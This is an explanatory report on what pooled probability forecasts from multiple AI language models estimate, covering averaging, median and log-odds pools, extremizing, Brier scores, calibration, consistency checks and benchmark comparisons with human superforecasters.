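# What pooled forecasts from many AI models actually estimate

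## What a pooled AI forecast is and how it is judged

A pooled AI forecast is a single probability computed from several probabilities that AI models have given for the same event. The probabilities can come from different models or from asking one model several times. Most of the models are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in words. Statisticians have combined forecasts from human experts and numerical models for decades, and the builders of AI forecasting systems adopted their formulas. People use the pooled number like any other probability, to place a bet or to plan for a bad outcome, but the researchers who produce such forecasts disagree about what the number estimates.

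Suppose five models estimate the probability that a central bank will cut its interest rate at its next meeting, and their forecasts are 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90. The linear pool is their average, 3.50/5 = 0.70. The median, or middle forecast, is also 0.70. The log-odds pool first converts each probability p to the natural logarithm of its odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which gives 0.20, 0.41, 0.85, 1.10 and 2.20. Their average is 0.95, which converts back to a probability of 1/(1+e^−0.95) = 0.72.

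The rules differ mainly in how much weight they give a confident forecast. If the most confident of the five forecasts moves from 0.90 to 0.99, the median stays at 0.70, the linear pool rises to 0.72 and the log-odds pool rises to 0.81, because the same change in probability is a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1. Averaging returns a compromise, as *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (2026) notes, whereas rules that work with logarithms can return a more confident forecast when the sources agree and the weights add up to more than one. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) fit a weight for each model to past questions and leave the sum of the weights free. With a weight of 1 instead of one fifth on each of the five original forecasts, the log-odds formula returns 0.99, which is higher than any of them. Statisticians call this push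 toward 0 or 1 extremizing.

So the same five answers can yield 0.70, 0.72 or 0.99 as the probability of the rate cut. No model's answer was 0.72, and it is unclear whose probability each of these numbers is or what information it is based on.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a forecast from a model is to ask it for a probability. The prompt states the question, the date and the rule for deciding the answer, and the model gives a number, sometimes after some reasoning. Another way is to ask the same question many times and use the share of "yes" answers as the probability, so seven in ten can be read as 70%. The two methods can give different probabilities for the same model. Peng and colleagues therefore define a forecaster as a model version together with its prompt and the information it receives, so one model with two prompts counts as two forecasters.

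Most serious systems also let the model search for news. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys these systems and arranges them on a scale, from a model that answers a single prompt to one that searches, reads, calls other programs and revises its forecast before answering. In the paper's notation, the output is always an estimate of P(Z = 1 | I), the probability that the event happens given the information I available when the forecast is made. Two models that have read different articles are therefore estimating probabilities given different information, and a pooled forecast combines those estimates.

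In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked one such system, from the company FutureSearch, how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes and $8 in credits, it answered 7%, citing 212 sources. A rival system from the company Preseen answered 8.8%, and a skilled human forecaster said 5–10%, depending on an ambiguity in the wording. The three forecasts are strikingly close to one another, but nobody can check them against the actual infection rate until 2040.

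Forecasts can also be pooled by sampling one model repeatedly. A language model picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce 0.65 on one run and 0.75 on the next. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) estimates whether announced company takeovers will go through. Research agents first assemble a file on the deal, typically about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) long. A forecasting model then reads the file five times, and the system takes the median of its answers. The paper calls the five forecasts independent, but only the random choices are. The file and the model are the same each time, so if the research agents missed a hostile regulator, none of the five forecasts will account for it.

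Pooling many answers from one model thus removes sampling noise but leaves that model's typical opinion, including its blind spots. Pooling answers from different models can also cancel some of their mistakes, to the extent that those mistakes are independent. Many rosters (the list of models and the number of answers from each) combine the two approaches. Peng and colleagues report that one early benchmark pool used nine forecasts per question, from three models under three prompts each, while another study took the median of twelve different models. If the five rate-cut forecasts had all come from one model, the linear pool would still be 0.70, but the spread from 0.55 to 0.90 would show how much that model's answers vary, not whether other models disagree with it.

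### Calibration and the Brier score

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) argues that the difference between a forecast of 0.6 and one of 0.9 shows only over many events, since a single event either happens or does not. About 60 of 100 events forecast at 0.6 should happen, and about 90 of 100 forecast at 0.9. Forecasts that pass this test are calibrated. Höltgen's definition is broad, requiring only that the forecasts for a set of events add up to the number that occur. The usual definition is stricter and applies the test separately to each group of equal or similar forecasts, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. Under either definition, a planner with equal stakes in many events can add up the forecasts to estimate how many events to prepare for, but not which ones.

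The Brier score measures accuracy on each event as the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. These squared gaps are averaged over questions, and a lower score is better. A forecast of 0.70 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. If ten events are all forecast at 0.70 and seven happen, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49)/10 = 0.21. If only five happen, it is 0.29, which is worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always forecasting 50%.

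Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is p and reports f expects a score of (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds point out in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that if the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the best report would be 0 or 1 for any belief other than 50%. They propose the Brier Index, (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, which gives perfect forecasts 100% and constant 50% forecasts 50%. The index ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, but it is not a percentage of right answers. A reader commenting on their post rightly notes that on a single question the index is 100% minus the absolute difference, so the incentive to be honest weakens when there are few questions.

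A forecaster can easily be calibrated without being accurate. If a central bank cuts its rate at 30% of its meetings, a forecaster who announces 0.30 before every meeting is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, but doesn't help predict which meetings will bring a cut. The 30% is the base rate, the probability before any evidence specific to the case. A pool of five models that all forecast the base rate has the same defect. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check" that discredits forecasters who fail it but shows little about those who pass, since a forecaster with a crystal ball and one who always says 50% can both pass.

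Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, make the point exact by splitting the Brier score into two parts. The calibration part is the average squared gap between each forecast value and the frequency with which events given that value occurred. The refinement part is the variance left among events that received the same forecast; it is low when the forecaster has sorted the events well. In their example it rains every other day:

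| Forecast on rainy days / dry days | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |

The third forecaster is miscalibrated but still far better than the second, because it gives 75% on every wet day and 25% on every dry day. Anyone with a record of its forecasts could correct them by relabeling 75% as 100% and 25% as 0%, which would not work for the second forecaster. Foster and Hart add that a known procedure guarantees calibrated forecasts whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of weather. They therefore advise judging expertise by the Brier score.

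### Four candidates for the target

A pooled number's target is the quantity it is supposed to estimate, and the pooled 0.70 for the rate cut has four possible targets. It may be a summary of opinion, the average of what the five models believe. It may estimate the probability that follows from all the evidence the models hold between them, which could be well above 0.70 if each model has found a different reason to expect a cut. It may be a raw signal that becomes a probability only after someone has checked how often past events with the same reading occurred. If eight in ten of them did, the probability is 0.80. Or it may be one shared opinion repeated five times, because the models learned from much the same text and read the same news.

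The bank's decision will not show which forecast is right. If the bank cuts, the squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.70, 0.04 for 0.80 and almost zero for 0.99. If it holds, the errors are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.98. With a single decision, the forecast closest to the outcome always scores best. Telling the forecasts apart takes many events, and more when they are closer together. Distinguishing a true frequency of 0.70 from one of 0.72 by two standard errors takes roughly 2,100 independent questions that all got the same forecast.

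Even 2,100 outcomes would not test the first candidate, because 0.70 can be the average of five models' beliefs even if the models are badly wrong about central banks. The second candidate assumes that a given body of evidence fixes a single probability, which Höltgen denies. On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method that turns selected features of the situation into a number. He cites the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie, presumably from statistics on women with a particular gene mutation. Doctors who grouped patients differently would have given her a different number, and both methods could be calibrated. A pool is also a prediction method in this sense, and the choice of models and formula is part of it.

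### ForecastBench and the parity statement

A forecasting benchmark supplies large numbers of outcomes. The main one that compares AI systems with skilled humans is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) uses only questions whose answers nobody knew when the forecasts were submitted. This rules out contamination, where a model has already seen the answer in its training data. New question sets come out every two weeks. Some questions come from templates applied to public data series, such as whether a country will see more riots next month than its recent average. The rest come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the two kinds count equally toward the overall score.

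The institute adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty because forecasters answer different questions at different times. In the design that Karger and colleagues published, a market question that hasn't yet resolved is scored against the previous day's crowd forecast on the platform, so until the event resolves, a model does well by staying close to human opinion. Some models mostly copied the market prices they were given. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompt.

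The human baseline is also a pool: the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with consistently strong records in forecasting tournaments. In the benchmark's first round, in 2024, they clearly beat every AI system. By October 2025 they still led, with a score of 0.081 against 0.101 for the best model, and a trend line the Forecasting Research Institute published a few months later projected parity in May 2027. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, already lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system, Cassi's, is also a pool, but instead of a fixed formula it uses another language model to weigh the reasoning of several forecasting models and write the final number.

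"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. The institute gives a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, meaning that if the two sides were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large 41% of the time. For xAI and Google DeepMind the p-values are between 0.14 and 0.16, so their evidence for parity is weaker. The comparison is weakest on the human side, because the institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and estimates the change over the two years since by statistical extrapolation, which it admits grows less reliable with time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

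Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, raised this objection in *Not So Fast*. In 2024 its superforecasters worked mostly alone and updated their forecasts little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams, which do better than individuals. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the institute also acknowledges that the baseline is frozen. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* adds that the questions resolved so far tend to have short horizons and involve data series, so the benchmark is a poor guide to novel political events.

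Later evidence suggests that AI systems and the best human forecasters are nearly equal on ordinary questions. In the summer 2026 contest at the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals finished ahead of the ten best bots, but the margin could easily be due to chance (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, judged in November that specialised systems equal or beat the best humans on such questions, with general-purpose models about six months behind. He is less confident about forecasts of AI progress and about conditional questions (if one event happens, how likely is another?), where AI systems did significantly worse about a year earlier. He reports that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. One miss at 5% proves little,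 but Alexander complains that forecasts of AI progress have missed in the same direction every year.

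## The view that the pool is an average of model beliefs

On the most modest reading, the pooled 0.70 for the rate cut describes only the five models, not what the central bank will do. The average of a sample estimates the mean of the population the sample came from. When one model answers the same prompt ten times, the average estimates the model's expected answer to that prompt, which is the value the average would approach as the model gave more answers. When the answers come from several models, the average estimates the mean across the models someone chose to include.

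This reading requires only that the answers be a fair sample, whereas the others need some premise about the world, for example that the models have read different evidence or that future questions will resemble past ones. The spread of the answers shows how precise the estimate is. If single answers from one model typically fall 0.10 from its expected answer, the average of ten typically falls 0.10/√10, or about 0.03, from it. A forecaster can calculate this on the day of the forecast, before the outcome is known.

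### Why the mean rather than the median

A median also summarizes a set of answers. The best argument for the mean appears when a question has more than two outcomes. Suppose three models forecast whether the bank will cut its rate, hold it or raise it, and each model's probabilities add up to 1:

| | Cut | Hold | Raise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
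| Model C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mean | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Median | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The means have to total 1 because each model's probabilities total 1, and averaging preserves that total. The medians don't have to, and here they total only 0.70. A log-odds pool of each column totals 0.96. Dividing each median by 0.70 would make them total 1, but then the pooled probability of a cut would depend on the probabilities the models gave to a raise.

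A theorem generalizes the argument from this example. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, credit it to Aczél and Wagner in 1980 and McConway in 1981. Eventwise independence requires the pooled probability of an event to depend only on the members' probabilities for that event. Unanimity preservation requires the pool to return the members' shared opinion when they agree on everything. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the only rules that meet both conditions are linear pools with the same weights for every event. Instead of unanimity preservation, the original proofs used a slightly different condition, zero preservation, which requires the pool to give probability 0 to any event that every member gives probability 0. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) also lists this condition.

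McConway also showed that eventwise independence is equivalent to what he called the marginalization property, which means that merging outcomes before or after pooling gives the same result. For example, to find the probability of "no raise", one can add each model's numbers for cut and hold, which gives 0.90, 0.90 and 0.60, and average them to get 0.80. Adding the pooled 0.40 and 0.40 gives the same answer. With medians, merging first gives 0.90 and pooling first gives 0.60. The discrepancy never arises on yes/no questions, because the median forecast for "no" is always 1 minus the median forecast for "yes". This helps explain why builders who test on yes/no benchmarks use medians without trouble.

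Despite this tidiness, the linear pool gives different results depending on whether the forecasts are averaged before or after the models update on new evidence. Suppose two models put an event at 0.2 and 0.8, and then a report comes out that is four times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it isn't. Averaging first gives 0.5, which the report raises to 0.80. If each model updates first, they reach 0.50 and 0.94, and the average is 0.72. Statisticians call a rule externally Bayesian if the order makes no difference, so the linear pool is not externally Bayesian. It can also make events dependent when every model considers them independent. If one model gives two independent events 0.2 each and the other gives them 0.8 each, the pool gives each event 0.5 but gives 0.34 to both happening, where independence would require 0.25. Dietrich and List point out that most other rules also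 fail to preserve independence, and they doubt that a good rule must always do so.

*Combining Probability Distributions*, the 1986 review by Genest and Zidek, is the classic survey of this field. *Aggregating Learned Probabilistic Beliefs* (2013) draws on it for the linear pool's virtues, but reports that many specialists dismissed the rule because it mishandles new evidence. No formula can be externally Bayesian and also have the marginalization property. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Lindley, and also Genest and Zidek, answered this by arguing that a pooled distribution is nobody's belief, so it need not behave as one person's beliefs should. This defense fits the modest reading of the pool as an average of model beliefs. Dietrich and List similarly conclude that linear pooling is well justified as a fair procedure for representing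 opinions but poorly justified as a way of reaching the best-supported probability.

### The gain that averaging guarantees

The linear pool does have one property that concerns accuracy, and it needs no assumptions about the forecasters. Let p₁ to pₙ be the forecasts, p̄ their average and y the outcome, 0 or 1. Each error splits into two parts: pᵢ − y = (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y). Squaring it gives (pᵢ − p̄)² + 2(pᵢ − p̄)(p̄ − y) + (p̄ − y)². Now average over all the forecasts. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from an average sum to zero, and rearranging the rest gives

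(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) apply this identity to pools of AI models in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* and credit it to Krogh and Vedelsby (1994).

For the original five rate-cut forecasts (0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.90), the spread is 0.015. If the bank cuts, the five squared errors average 0.105 and the pool's is 0.09. If it holds, they average 0.505 and the pool's is 0.49. The gain is 0.015 either way, so a user knows its size before the bank decides. Using the median does not guarantee a gain. In the three-outcome example, if the bank cuts, the three models' squared errors on "cut" average 0.38, while the mean scores 0.36 and the median scores 0.49.

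The guarantee is relative to the average member, whose score is what a user would expect from picking a model at random. A user who knows which model is best may do better with that model than with the pool. If the bank cuts, the model that answered 0.90 scores 0.01, which is better than the pool's 0.09. The guarantee also doesn't make the pool calibrated. If every model answers 0.20 too high on every question, the pool is also 0.20 too high, and the spread is the same as it would be without the bias. Even when the individual forecasts are well calibrated, their average tends to be under-confident.

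Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, measured the gain from pooling in a system whose agents search the news independently before each gives a probability. On a set of ForecastBench questions, one randomly chosen answer per question had a Brier score of 0.1182, while the mean of ten answers scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. On a separate set of 1,610 prediction-market questions, most of the gain came from the first five answers, and increasing to fifteen added only a little.

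The identity explains why the gain levels off. If n answers are independent draws from one forecaster, the expected squared error of their average is the squared error of the expected answer plus 1/n of the variance between answers. Averaging ten answers therefore removes nine tenths of that variance. A gain of 0.0042 implies a variance of about 0.0047, so single answers typically fell about 7 percentage points from the system's expected answer. Averaging unlimited answers would have lowered the score only to about 0.1135, because the remaining error is that of the expected answer.

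Alur and colleagues also tried to beat the mean by giving the ten forecasts to another language model. It scored 0.1191 when told to pick the best forecast and 0.1168 when allowed to weigh them and write its own number, both worse than plain averaging. A supervising model that ran new searches on the points of disagreement reached 0.1125, but it did so by adding evidence, which the averaging view does not cover. Averaging also helped with a newer model. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, averaged ten runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search, and the Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1417.

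### Twelve models against 925 people

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) provided early evidence for averaging across different models in Study 1 of *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*. They used 31 yes/no questions from a Metaculus tournament that ran from October 2023 to January 2024 and drew forecasts from 925 people. They asked twelve models each question three times, without any special search system, and took the median of all the answers. The model crowd had a Brier score of 0.20 and the median human forecast 0.19, where lower is better, a difference well within chance (p = 0.85). The models also beat the 0.25 earned by always answering 50%, though the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.026).

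Thirty-one questions are enough to show that the pool carries some information, but too few to show that it equals the human crowd. Scores varied so much from question to question that the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.04, so the result is compatible with a model crowd anywhere from 0.07 better than the people to 0.09 worse. The superforecasters' lead over the best model on ForecastBench in October 2025 was only 0.02, which a study of this size could easily miss. Schoenegger and colleagues ran an equivalence test, which the pool passed, but it counted any difference below 0.081 as equal, a margin they acknowledge is wide. A pool that scored 0.27, worse than forecasting 50% on every question, would have fallen within it. Separating 0.20 from 0.19 by two standard errors would take about 2,000 questions with their method, and fewer with one that compares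 the two crowds question by question.

The models also leaned towards "yes". Their average answer was 57%, while 14 of the 31 events, or 45%, happened. With so few outcomes, luck alone could move the 45% by about 9 points, so the size of the lean is uncertain. Pooling did not remove the lean, and a linear pool could not have, because averaging the answers to each question does not change their overall average. The pooled forecasts were overconfident too.

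The best single model, GPT-4, scored 0.15, better than the pool's 0.20. The pool did beat the average of the twelve models' individual scores, which was 0.23. The identity gives no reason to expect more, and because this pool was a median, it does not strictly guarantee even this much. GPT-4's lead is uncertain for the same reason as the study's other results. Only the weakest of the twelve models, Cohere's Coral, which scored 0.38, differed from others by more than chance could explain.

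### Whether the answers are beliefs

So far this report has needed only the term "the model's expected answer." Calling the number a belief adds the claim that it reflects the model's degree of confidence in the event. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers mean such claims literally and that it is plausible, though unproven, that models have degrees of confidence. They are more doubtful about the measurements, because a stated percentage, a count of repeated answers and the probability that a model assigns to the word "true" could each fail to track whatever confidence the model has. The choice of measure matters for a pool even if the models have no beliefs, because the average of each measure estimates a different mean.

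Beliefs should also be consistent with each other. Someone who thinks a rate cut is 70% likely should think "no cut" is 30% likely, and rewording the question should change neither number. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tests models against ten rules of this kind. It measures a violation by the guaranteed profit a trader could make by betting against the forecaster. If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same election, a trader can sell it a $1 bet on each party for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out no more than $1. A pair of answers fails if it is at least as inconsistent as giving an event 50% and its opposite 60%. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the negation check on 58% of the pairs from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news articles. It failed the rewording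 check almost as often.

These failures only partly predict inaccuracy. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, consistency on conditional probabilities had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with better Brier scores on the two sets of questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Making a forecaster consistent by trading its answers against each other did not reliably improve its accuracy. A forecaster that always answers 50% passes the negation and rewording checks without using any information about the questions.

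Newer models do better on some rules. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), most models scored very well on two checks, one for outcomes that exclude each other and one for cases where one outcome implies another, as a bitcoin price above $220,000 implies one above $200,000. But those outcomes belonged to a single forecasting event, whereas Paleka and colleagues asked the model each question separately, which is probably harder. *OptimismBench* (2026) covers five more recent models, including Anthropic's Opus 4.6. They rated "A and B" as more likely than A alone in only 0–10% of cases, but when the evidence for an event grew stronger step by step, their probabilities moved the wrong way in 27–47% of cases.

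Averaging repeated runs can show whether such inconsistency is noise or part of the model's expected answer. Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 separately about an event, its opposite, and sets of outcomes of which exactly one must happen. In single runs, the probabilities of an event and its opposite typically added up to a total about 22 percentage points away from 1, and averaging ten runs halved that error to 11. For the sets of outcomes, the error was about 47 points in single runs and still 42 after averaging. Most of the inconsistency between an event and its opposite was therefore sampling noise, but the inconsistency within the sets is in the expected answers, so more runs will not remove it. Yuan and colleagues removed most of it by training a second model to read the reasoning behind related forecasts and reconcile them, though that model's Brier score of 0.1375 was not reliably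 better than the ten-run mean's.

This weakens the case for the linear pool, because its probabilities for a set of rival outcomes are guaranteed to add up to 1 only if each member's do. Otherwise, they add up to the average of the members' totals. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) raises a further objection with the example of a man who wants two professors' opinions. He includes a question about whether Richard Nixon is an extraterrestrial, and stops trusting any professor who gives it a positive probability. A linear pool that takes each question separately cannot use that warning. Similarly, if a model's probabilities for rival outcomes add up to 1.4, its users have a reason to discount it on all of them, but the pool does not take this into account.

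Together these results suggest that the pool estimates the models' average answer to one wording of a question, which is narrower than their average belief. A forecaster could ask each model about both the event and its opposite and average the implied probabilities, but the result would still be an average over prompts that someone chose.

### Who belongs in the average

The other difficulty with the averaging view is that a poll samples from an existing population of voters, but there is no comparable list of models. Schoenegger and colleagues counted GPT-4 with and without web access as two of their twelve models, and they also counted Google's PaLM 2 separately from the Bard chatbot that ran on it. Someone else could reasonably have counted each pair once. In the rate-cut example, leaving out the model that answered 0.90 lowers the average to 0.65, and counting it twice raises the average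 to 0.73, though nothing about the central bank has changed.

Missing answers also change which models are being averaged. *Aggregating forecasts of chance from incoherent and abstaining experts* notes that simple averaging requires every forecaster to be consistent and to answer every question. Schoenegger and colleagues got 1,007 of their 1,116 planned forecasts, partly because of technical failures and partly because two models declined some questions. The models in their crowd therefore varied somewhat from question to question.

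The reply is that the population need not occur naturally, as long as it is declared. A stock index is meaningful because its publisher lists the companies and their weights and applies the same rules every day. A pool can work the same way if, before the questions open, its builder publishes the model versions, the prompts, the number of answers from each model and a rule for missing answers. The average then estimates a precisely defined quantity. If it falls from 0.70 to 0.62 in a week, the answers have changed, because the set of models is the same.

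This reply succeeds, but it makes the number less useful to someone whose money or plans depend on the forecast. Two builders with different declared rosters can publish 0.65 and 0.73 as the probability of the same rate cut and both be right, because they are estimating different means. The averaging view gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The obvious reason would be accuracy, and builders do choose rosters that way. Aitchison and colleagues, for example, scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five answers among five models on 113 resolved questions and reported the best. Someone who picks a roster for its past accuracy wants to estimate the probability of the event, not the models' average opinion.

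## The view that the pool combines the models' evidence

Someone whose money depends on the rate cut wants to know how likely the cut is given the models' evidence, rather than the average model's forecast. On the evidence view, the pool should estimate the probability that someone would assign if they had all the information behind the forecasts and reasoned from it correctly. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016) call this ideal the oracular aggregator in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. It can lie outside the range of the forecasts. If one model has read that inflation fell sharply and another has read that a bank official hinted at a cut, each might forecast a 70% chance of a cut, but someone who had read both reports could reasonably be more confident.

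The person pooling normally sees only the forecasts, not the reports. Satopää and colleagues therefore define a second benchmark, the revealed aggregator, which is the best probability anyone could infer from the forecasts alone. How far it falls short of the first benchmark depends on how the forecasters' information overlaps.

### Multiplying the odds

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds, p/(1 − p). New evidence multiplies the odds of an event by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. If the odds at the base rate are O₀, the first model's evidence has likelihood ratio L₁, and that model reasons correctly, then its forecast has odds O₁ = O₀ × L₁. The same holds for every other model.

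Now suppose that the models' evidence is conditionally independent, which means that for someone who already knew the outcome, one model's evidence would give no clue to another's. Then the likelihood ratios multiply, and the odds given all the evidence are O₀ × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ. Whoever pools the forecasts doesn't see the likelihood ratios, but can recover each one by dividing that model's odds by O₀. Substituting gives

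combined odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, derive the rule this way and credit it to a 1982 paper by Robert Bordley. Each forecast already includes the base rate, so multiplying n forecasts counts it n times, and the division removes the n − 1 repeats.

With a base rate of 50%, O₀ is 1 and dividing by it changes nothing. Two forecasts of 70% have odds of 7/3 each. Multiplying them gives odds of 5.44, or a probability of 84.5%. But if both models read the same article, there is only one piece of evidence and the combined probability stays at 70%.

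With a base rate of 10%, O₀ is 1/9. Two forecasts of 30% have odds of 3/7 each, with a product of 0.184. Dividing by 1/9 gives odds of 1.65, or a probability of about 62%. Two forecasts below 50% therefore combine into one above 50%, because each model found evidence that nearly quadrupled the odds. Without the division, the result would be 15.5%, which is lower than either forecast even though both models had raised their estimates above the base rate. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes this error as double-counting the prior.

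A pooler can't tell from the forecasts alone which combined probability is right. Satopää and colleagues illustrate this with a basket that holds one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see a flip that lands heads. Both correctly put the chance that the coin is two-headed at 2/3. The combined probability is still 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but 4/5 if they saw different flips. The forecasts are identical in both cases, so the pooler has to know something about the evidence behind them.

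### Why averaging calibrated forecasts gives an under-confident pool

In the version with separate flips, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, giving a 2/3 probability that the coin is two-headed after seeing heads and 0 after seeing tails. Their average is not calibrated. When both see heads, the average is 2/3, but the coin is two-headed 4/5 of the time. When one sees heads and the other tails, the average is 1/3, but the coin must be fair. In both cases, the average is too close to the 50% base rate.

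Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that an average of distinct calibrated forecasts is always uncalibrated and under-confident. The covariance between a calibrated forecaster's forecasts and the outcomes equals the variance of its forecasts, so the covariance between the average forecast and the outcomes equals the members' average variance. By the identity behind the linear pool's guaranteed gain, that average variance is the variance of the average forecast, V, plus the typical spread of the members around it, S. The straight line that best predicts outcomes from the average therefore has a slope of (V + S)/V, or 1 + S/V, whereas a calibrated forecast would have a slope of 1.

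In the coin example V is 1/18 and S is 1/36, so the slope is 1.5. On average, when the pooled forecast is 10 points above the base rate, the event's frequency is 15 points above it. The best correction of this kind multiplies the pool's distance from the base rate rather than from 50%. The two are the same here only because half of the coins are two-headed. If calibrated forecasters agree on every question, S is zero and no correction is needed, because their average is as calibrated as any one of them.

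Peng and colleagues cite a 2014 paper by Baron and colleagues for two reasons to extremize. The first is that forecasters hold partly separate information. Each is rightly cautious about what others may know, and averaging keeps all of that caution even though the group as a whole knows more. The second is that probabilities are limited to between 0% and 100%, which pulls the average of noisy answers toward the middle. If the evidence supports 95%, a noisy answer can be far too low but at most 5 points too high. For example, errors of 1.5 in either direction on the log-odds scale would produce answers of 81% and 99%, which average 90%.

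The reasons require different corrections. Compression pulls an average toward the middle of the scale, so the correction is to move it away from 50%. Averaging log-odds instead of probabilities already removes much of the compression. If the forecasts draw on separate information, the correction is to move the average away from the base rate. When the pool lies between the base rate and 50%, as with the two forecasts of 30% on an event with a 10% base rate, the corrections go in opposite directions.

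### How much to extremize

In Satopää and colleagues' partial-information model, the right amount depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The model treats all the information relevant to the event as a collection of small positive and negative particles, and the event happens if their sum is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of the particles in one part of the collection and reports the correct probability given that sum. In the simplest version, each forecaster's part makes up a fraction δ of the collection, and any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their parts in common.

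The calculation uses probits. The probit of a probability p is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.52. The pooler averages the forecasters' probits, multiplies the average by

γ√(1 − δ) / √(1 − γδ), where γ = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ),

and converts the result back into a probability. Suppose two forecasters each see a fifth of the information and both answer 70%. If they see the same fifth, the multiplier is 1 and the pool is 70%. If half of what they see is shared, the multiplier is 1.39 and the pool is 77%. If nothing is shared, it is 2.31 and the pool is 89%. That is higher than the 84.5% from the Bayesian rule because the particles themselves decide the event: the two forecasters hold separate parts of the cause, whereas the rule treats their evidence as separate signs of the outcome.

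The model can estimate δ and λ from the forecasts on a single question, because better-informed forecasters tend to answer further from 50% and forecasters who share information tend to give similar answers. Satopää and colleagues tried this on 44 superforecasters' predictions of 123 world events. The model's pooled forecasts had a better Brier score than averages of the probabilities, log-odds or probits, and the plain average of probabilities did worst. They present this as a demonstration, not a full test, and the model assumes a 50% base rate although only 23 of the 123 events happened. The model also offers an explanation for why, in studies by the Good Judgment Project, the research team that had recruited these superforecasters, the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needed little or no extremizing. People who are well informed and discuss everything with each other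 have little separate information left to combine.

Often nobody knows the overlap. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, look for a fixed adjustment that works tolerably whatever it is. Their rule averages the n forecasts and multiplies the average's distance from the prior by

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1).

The factor is about 1.29 for two forecasters and 1.53 for five, and it approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number grows. It is a compromise, because the right factor depends on the forecasters' signals. In one example, the signals are independent and the quantity to be forecast is their sum, so the right factor is n, the number of forecasters. If all the forecasters have the same signal, the right factor is 1.

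Neyman and Roughgarden measure a rule by the share it captures of the possible improvement. The possible improvement is how much better someone with all the information would do than someone who always forecast the prior. With two forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 50% of that improvement, averaging guarantees 71%, and the extremized average guarantees 76%, which is the most any rule can guarantee. With five forecasters, the same three methods guarantee only 20%, 34% and 41%.

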